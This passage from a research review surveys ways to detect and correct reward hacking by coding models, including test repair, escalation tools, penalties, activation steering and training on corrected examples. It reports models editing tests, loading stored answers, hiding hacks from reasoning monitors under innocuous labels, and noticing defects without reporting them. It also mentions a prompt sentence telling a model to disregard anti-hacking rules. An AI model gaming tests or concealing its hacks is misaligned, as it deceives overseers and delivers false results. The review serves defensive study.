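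A review against the specification should reject these hacks, but the judges in the study often missed them. They detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In one case, a test contradicted the task by requiring Django to prefer an outdated database setting over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted this.

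Zhong and colleagues also let the models flag a task for a person and stop. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Reporting the defect instead of patching

If a test is wrong, the most useful output may be a report of the defect. In August 2026, Gomez tested this idea in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, using the nine EvilGenie problems that Gabor and colleagues had classed as ambiguous because their tests were faulty.

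Gomez gave some agents a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer, some a written policy against reward hacking, some both, and some neither. A further group had only a short instruction in the prompt. The report had to describe the problem, the approaches tried and what the reviewer should look at. Eight models attempted each problem five times under every condition, for 360 runs per condition.

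| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A short instruction | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The share of problems solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither and 52.5% with both. GPT-4o, given a list of known defects, judged that 153 of the agents' 154 reports named the actual defect. Only two of the agents that filed a report also hacked.

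Agents often noticed a defect without mentioning it in their answer. Across all five conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 213. Giving agents the tool wasn't enough either. They used it in 16.4% of runs when they had only the tool, and in 26.4% when they also had the policy.

All 19 hacks that remained with both measures in place came from two Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 55.6% to 24.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 24.4% to 17.8%, although the tool alone, the policy alone and the short instruction had each raised it. In 15 of the 19 runs, the agent had edited the test files.

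The submitted code can be correct even when a run edits the tests. Across the four main conditions, 95 runs included a test edit, and the submitted solution was correct in 70 of them. Gomez still counts these 70 as hacks, but a repair tool would only need to restore the test files. The developers would still have to correct the faulty test.

The study has two main limits. It covered only nine problems, and their hacking rates without any intervention ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. The tool's instructions also said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so part of the effect may come from that advice. Gomez adds that reports could be less honest where several agents compete, since an agent might file a false report against a rival.

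Nobody seems to have given a program repair tool such a channel, but the idea would be easy to apply. If every plausible correction fails the same test, the tool could stop and send a person that test, along with the sentence of the specification that the test seems to contradict.

### Where local edits have the best chance

Local edits should work best on an exploit that sits in one or two places and serves no other purpose. The developers also need a specification they trust and tests that somebody else wrote from it. The triangle function with one branch per visible test nearly meets these conditions if the developers also have independent tests, such as the one with sides 5, 7, 5.

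The results for GPT-5.1 partly support this, because small fixes matched new solutions when the necessary change was very small. But even a simple deletion can go wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues selected the 200 most complex changes from about 79,000 real ones that consisted only of deletions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79%. Even when the prompt gave the exact lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5%, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. Training may help, since adding deletion examples to a small model's training data reduced its tendency to leave in place code that should be deleted by 13.9 percentage points.

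No published experiment appears to have given a repair tool a set of hacked programs and measured how many it corrected. The deletion study is probably the closest, since its models had to remove code that the tests allowed them to keep. But that code was ordinary work that developers had decided to remove, not code written to game a test. *Auditing Reward Hackability* started with patches that exploited weak tests, but it repaired the tests, not the patches.

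## Should one correct the code, the tests or the model?

Replacing the special case in the triangle function corrects that program, but its tests would still accept the special case, and the model that wrote it hasn't changed.

If the hack happened during training, it has also already earned its reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's reward r becomes an *advantage*:

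advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. In an invented group of 16 attempts, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0:

| Attempts | Advantage with the original tests | Advantage if the tests reject the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hacks | +1.48 | −0.26 |
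| 1 honest solution | +1.48 | +3.87 |
| 11 honest failures | −0.67 | −0.26 |

With the original tests, training reinforces each of the four hacks as strongly as the one honest solution. If the tests are repaired, it reinforces only the honest solution. Correcting the four hacked programs afterwards has no effect on training in either case. But if the group contained no honest solution, the repaired tests would give every attempt 0, and the model would learn nothing from the task.

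### Repairing the tests during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Tencent, November 2026), Lu, Mao and colleagues repaired tests while a model was training on them. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They call a task's specification, repository and verifier its *environment*. An attempt that passes by hacking keeps its reward, so the model has no immediate reason to disguise what it did. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then tries to repair the environment before the task comes up again.

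Five detectors examine the attempts that pass. They look for:

- edits to the tests, their configuration or the helpers they rely on
- reads of data files or system settings while the tests run
- interference with the result, such as a custom equality operator, an early exit or a run in which no test executed
- answers that change when the program runs in a clean copy of the project, without those files and settings
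- disagreements between passing attempts at the same task.

The last detector uses *differential fuzzing*, which is differential testing on automatically generated inputs. The system derives five new inputs from the specification, runs the passing attempts on them and looks for disagreements. It also checks unanimous answers against the specification.

The repair model can then combine seven kinds of edit:

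1. Run the verifier in a separate process.
2. Make the tests and their supporting code read-only.
3. Move stored answers to a place that only the verifier can read.
4. Delete leftover copies of test data.
5. Remove system settings that leak answers.
6. Compare outputs as plain data and check that the right number of tests ran.
7. Add tests for boundary cases, with expected outputs from the reference solution.

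The first six edits protect the scoring machinery and the stored answers. Only the seventh makes the tests check more of what the program does.

The system accepts a repair if it passes three gates:

- The specification, the function signatures and the existing scored assertions are unchanged, and no test has a skip marker.
- Every exploit that prompted the repair now fails.
- The reference solution still passes, and so do earlier solutions that passed without setting off a detector.

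These gates reverse the usual repair check, in which the tests stay fixed and the tool edits the program until it passes. The repair model instead edits the tests until a known bad program fails and at least one known good program passes, while the programs stay fixed. When every test passes, a repair tool has no evidence of a fault. The hack provides that evidence because it is a program that should fail but doesn't.

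For example, the known bad version of the triangle function has a special case for sides 2, 3, 2, and the known good version has the proper condition.

| Proposed new test | Bad version | Good version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 is isosceles | Passes | Passes | Reject: the hack survives |
| 5, 7, 5 is scalene | Passes | Fails | Reject: the expected answer is wrong |
| 6, 7, 6 is equilateral | Fails | Fails | Reject: it blocks the correct program too |
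| 5, 7, 5 is isosceles | Fails | Passes | Accept |

The accepted test can still be too narrow. A function with special cases for both (2, 3, 2) and (5, 7, 5) would pass it. A repaired test suite can therefore overfit to a known hack, just as a patch can overfit to known tests. The system would then have to detect the new hack and repair the tests again.

The gates also protect valid solutions from false alarms. If a detector flags a valid solution, the repair model has to make that solution fail while the reference solution passes, which is impossible if both behave the same way. Among 29,709 valid passing attempts, the detectors triggered 448 unnecessary repair jobs, and the gates rejected every proposed repair.

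This protection is weaker when the specification is vague. In the Updo task, for example, the description allowed two answers, but the reference solution gave only one. A test that accepts only that answer could pass all three gates unless a known good solution gave the other. The gates also forbid changes to existing assertions, so this method can't correct a test that contradicts the specification.

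### What the repairs achieved

Without any intervention, the model hacked in 36.9% of its attempts, averaged over 160 training steps. With online repair, the rate was 0.06%. Lu and colleagues then tested the trained models on 120 other tasks whose loopholes they had left open. Pass@8, the share of tasks a model really solved in at least one of eight attempts, was 24.2% before training, 21.7% after ordinary training and 46.7% after training with online repair.

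Repairing the tests before training was much less effective than online repair. Working only from the untrained model's behavior, the same repair model fixed nine of the 256 training environments, and hacking during training stayed at 37.2%. Copying those fixes to similar environments protected 192 of the 256 and raised Pass@8 to 41.7%. Online repair protected all 256 with 11 direct repairs and 341 copied fixes.

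A separate experiment covered 32 tasks in which the first six edits were already in place but the tests had only two or three examples. One task asks for the largest value of gcd(a XOR b, a AND b) over all b from 1 to a − 1, where gcd is the greatest common divisor and XOR and AND are bitwise operations. The visible tests use a = 3 and a = 7, and both answers are 1. The model's program returned 1 for every a of the form 2ᵏ − 1, which is wrong for a = 15, where b = 5 gives 5. The program touches no protected file and gives the same output in a clean copy of the project, so only differential fuzzing could expose the error.

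On these tasks, the other four detectors left the hacking rate at about 22%. Adding differential fuzzing led to 88 rounds of new tests and cut the rate to 2.1%. That is nearly three rounds per task, which suggests that the first new tests were often too narrow. The fuzzing did not help the model solve more of the held-out tasks in this short experiment, where pass@8 was 35.0% with or without it.

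The new tests took their expected outputs from reference solutions. In the main experiment, a version without reference solutions did almost as well, with a Pass@8 of 45.8%. It relied on earlier solutions that no detector had flagged, so an unnoticed hack could end up among the examples it treated as good.

These results come from a model with four billion parameters, one random seed per condition and Python tasks with a single round of edits. The researchers built the loopholes into the tasks and first trained the model on 3,000 examples of hacking. The detectors caught all 731 exploits of two kinds absent from the model's training, but those were planted too. Real repositories probably contain loopholes that none of the five detectors would detect.

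### Running the new test instead of judging it

Lu and colleagues run programs to decide whether a repair works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, by Shreshth Rajan, shows what can go wrong with using a language model for this instead.

Rajan started with eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch. One language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, and another judged whether they would. Rajan then ran the judged tests on both the correct patch and the wrong one. The judge had approved 92 tests. Running them could settle 61 of those verdicts, and 30 of the 61 were wrong. In 14 cases, the new test failed on the correct patch. In the other 16, it passed on both patches, so it did not block the wrong one.

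In the run that relied entirely on the judge, the judge marked seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but only one was. The June 2026 version of the paper counted nine of 11 tasks as repaired based on such verdicts. The November version withdraws that result.

Discarding tests that fail on the correct patch removes only one kind of error. When Rajan did this, the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts, every time because the test passed on both the correct and the incorrect patch. A sound check must also confirm that each test fails on a patch known to be incorrect.

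With both checks in place, repair worked well on a larger scale. Rajan examined the data other researchers had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B and found 324 wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One fix checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. For 290 of the 324, a language model wrote a test that passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong one. Language models also labelled the fixes as right or wrong, and no person checked the labels.

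The number of environments that need repair depends on which model looks for loopholes. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong patch that passed for 22.4% of them, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Both models saw part of the correct patch, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Even a thorough repair can miss loopholes. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, yet Rajan found hacks for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Developers therefore need to keep checking their tests as models improve.

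### Letting the model rewrite its instructions

Sometimes the fault is in the written instructions. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tried having the model fix them itself, in four steps:

1. The model does the task under the flawed instructions.
2. It explains how its answer meets those instructions.
3. With the answer and the explanation in view, it rewrites the instructions.
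4. It does the task again under the new version.

In the writing experiment, Gallego hid a promise in the marking criteria of full marks for using an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant". On average across five models, 59% of the first answers contained the word, compared with 3.2% after the rewrite. Telling the models not to hack left the rate at about 42%. Another model, using the original criteria, scored the revised answers at least as high as the first ones.

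The coding experiment used two agents working on a modified version of Pokémon Red. A note in their configuration files claimed that a benchmark rewarded them for ending every text with a question. The agents followed the note in 69% of cases, and in none after rewriting the files. Each agent had only eight tasks, and the hack affected the wording of texts, not the behaviour of code.

Gallego planted an obvious flaw in each set of instructions, and an agent that obeys a sentence in its configuration file is arguably doing what it was told. The method also has no check that keeps the specification fixed, as Lu and colleagues' first gate does. A model that can rewrite its own instructions might remove a difficult requirement along with a bad one, so a person should compare the original instructions with the rewritten ones.

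### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

Fixing the tests doesn't undo what a model has already learned. Lu and colleagues started online repair partway through training, on a model that was hacking in 88.3% of its attempts. The rate on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps. But at the end of training, the same model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts on the 120 tasks with open loopholes. A model trained with online repair from the start hacked in none of its attempts on those tasks, presumably because it never learned to hack.

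Developers more often correct the model itself, by penalising detected hacks or leaving them out of training. Lu and colleagues compared these approaches in the same set-up. "Execution" in the table means the first four detectors, without differential fuzzing.

| What followed a detected hack | Hacking during training | Hacking on open tasks | Pass@8 on open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
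| Penalty, from a judge that read the reasoning and the code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, from a judge that read only the code | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, from execution | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Removal of the whole task, from execution | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Removal of the attempt, from execution | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair of the tests, from execution | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

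Training with a judge that read the model's reasoning led the model to hide its hacks. The share of passing attempts in which the code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. In one attempt, the model loaded stored test answers and called this "cache preheating". After step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of hacks. Reviewers could still inspect the code, but anyone who relied on the model's explanation would have been misled.

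Hiding the reasoning and comments from the judge prevented this, but the judge then misclassified 5.6% of valid solutions as hacks. The execution-based penalty also affected valid programs, mostly because slow ones timed out in the clean copy of the project. It cancelled the reward of more than ten valid solutions for every hack.

Removing whole tasks failed because one flagged attempt was enough to remove a task, and by step 55, 251 of the 256 tasks were gone. Removing only the flagged attempts worked much better, though it left nothing to learn from on some hard tasks. The model trained with repaired tests solved 56 of the 120 held-out tasks, compared with 48 for the model trained with flagged attempts removed. This lead is modest, given that each method was run only once.

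Results vary between runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at a 2026 conference, compared penalties and other interventions on Qwen3-4B. The best of them performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant rise in hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated every condition with ten seeds. In their coding tasks, the same model could redefine the function that ran its tests. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in hacking, whether the detector was a language-model judge or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's activations), because the model learned to produce hacks that the detector misjudged.

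Artificial detectors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even at 70% accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the model to exploit. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A detector's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicted how well it would work as a penalty.

### Why the alternative to hacking matters

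That comparison depends on how often an honest attempt succeeds. Wong and colleagues found that easier training problems reduced hacking, with or without a detector. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the same idea with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which could overwrite their tests.

At the start of training, the models rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new checks. They then switched to honest solutions, which rarely passed. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always succeeded.

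Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions brought too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update and lowered the limit from 50 to 10. Hacking returned sooner at lower limits. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did. Making honest success more likely can therefore help, but only if the model is capable enough.

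They also designed a penalty based on the model's activations. From 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code, they worked out a direction that separates taking a shortcut from doing a task properly. They then scored each attempt along that direction. If the score is z standard deviations above the group's average, the reward r becomes

r′ = r × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

The sigmoid function is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. The setting α controls the strength of the penalty.

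A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5, and a program that compiled but failed earned 0.5. With α = 1, the reward for a hack at z = 1 falls to 3.5 × (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.94, which is still more than an honest failure earns. With α = 2, it falls to about −1.62, and the reward is negative for every successful attempt with an above-average score. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. Hacks with below-average scores are not penalized, which may be why hacking didn't disappear.

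The table shows the results after training. "Solved" is the share of LeetCode problems each model solved when it couldn't overwrite the tests.

| Intervention | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing the shortcut direction as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
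| Penalty from the shortcut direction, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The models solved 15.2% and 6.8% when they trained without access to the tests, and no penalty did as well. Wu and Tang note that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than changing how the model trains, and say they left the access open to study hacking under controlled conditions.

### Changing representations in a finished model

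Suppressing the shortcut direction worked poorly in that experiment, perhaps because training continued and the models' weights could adapt to the suppression. A model whose training has ended can't adapt this way. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried similar methods on Qwen3.5-27B without training it further.

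They took records of the model working on impossible programming tasks and compared its activations when it decided to hack with those when it declined. The difference gave a direction **v** that points towards hacking. While the model reasons, the method measures how far its activations **h** extend in that direction, p = **v** · **h**. If p is above a limit τ, it subtracts the excess:

**h** ← **h** − max(0, p − τ) **v**

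Activations below the limit stay as they are, so most of the model's work should be unaffected. Another version adds a vector, trained to make honest statements more likely, at every step of the reasoning. The researchers also tried putting written rules against hacking in the prompt.

| Intervention | Hacked an impossible task | Submitted honest work on it | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
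| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Limit on the hacking direction (τ = −8) | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Trained vector, at the best setting | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from two runs on each of 30 tasks, so small differences may be due to chance. The model had hacked ten of the 30 tasks before, so the 27% is not a general rate.

The written rules did about as well as the changes to activations, but most of the improvement disappeared when a sentence in the user's message told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule against this. Meek and colleagues argue that changing the activations is more robust, but they didn't test this, because they tried the opposing sentence only against the written rules.

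### Training on corrected mistakes

Another option is to show the model what it should have done. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares this with removing bad examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless ones raised its hacking score on new tasks from 20.9 to 63.5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Deleting 151 of the hacking examples and retraining the model left the score almost unchanged. Replacing them with good-faith answers to the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points and improved the quality of the answers. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples thus removed about half of the increase in the score. The experiment used one model and examples written for it, so it doesn't show how well correction works on habits learned through reinforcement learning.

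Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar step in building a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters. In early experiments, the model often looked up published fixes instead of working them out. Xiaomi collected these cases and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, revise the step where it went wrong and continue properly from there. The revised text keeps the original mistake recognisable and makes the correction explicit. It resembles the pairs of buggy and fixed code used to train repair tools, except that it corrects a decision instead of code.

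Xiaomi added the examples before reinforcement learning and reports that they improved the model's alignment, but gives no separate figure for their effect. The company also removed leaked solutions from the task environments and had an agent attack the environments until it found no more exploits. During training, a grading agent cancelled the reward for confirmed hacks, which stayed below 2% of attempts. The examples or any of the other measures may have contributed to that rate.

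*Correct, Don't Delete* and Xiaomi both need examples of hacks to correct. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) instead uses a form of regularisation, which constrains how training changes the model. According to the paper, this suppressed hacking without a hack detector or any change to the reward, in a coding experiment where the hacking rate otherwise reached 49.8%.

### Who can apply each correction

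The table compares the corrections by what they need and what they leave unfixed. The last two columns are largely inferences from how each method works. A "finished assistant" is one that the user can prompt but not retrain.

| Correction | What it needs | What it leaves unfixed | Can the user of a finished assistant apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the submitted code | The location of the hack and a way to check the intended behaviour | The tests and the model's tendency | Yes |
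| Repair the tests | An example of the hack and a correct solution | Unknown loopholes and habits the model already has | Yes, for their own tests |
| Rewrite the instructions | A flaw that the model or a person can recognise | The tests and the model | Yes |
| Penalise or discard hacks | A reliable detector and control of training | The loophole, and hacks that the detector misses | No |
| Change the activations | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals | The tests and the model's weights | Only if they run an open model themselves |
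| Train on corrected examples | Pairs of hacks and honest answers, and control of training | The tests | Only by fine-tuning an open model |

Repairing the tests early is the best-supported option for developers who control training, though most of the evidence comes from one study of a small model. If a model has already learned to reward hack, they also need to change the model, because repaired tests protect only the tasks that use them.

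Someone using an already trained assistant can make the tests read-only and tell it not to game them, though other instructions may override that one. They can also use a hack to check new tests, each of which should fail on the original submission and pass on a corrected version. A person still has to check the corrected version and the test's expected answer against the specification, because a test based on a wrong correction would reject honest work.
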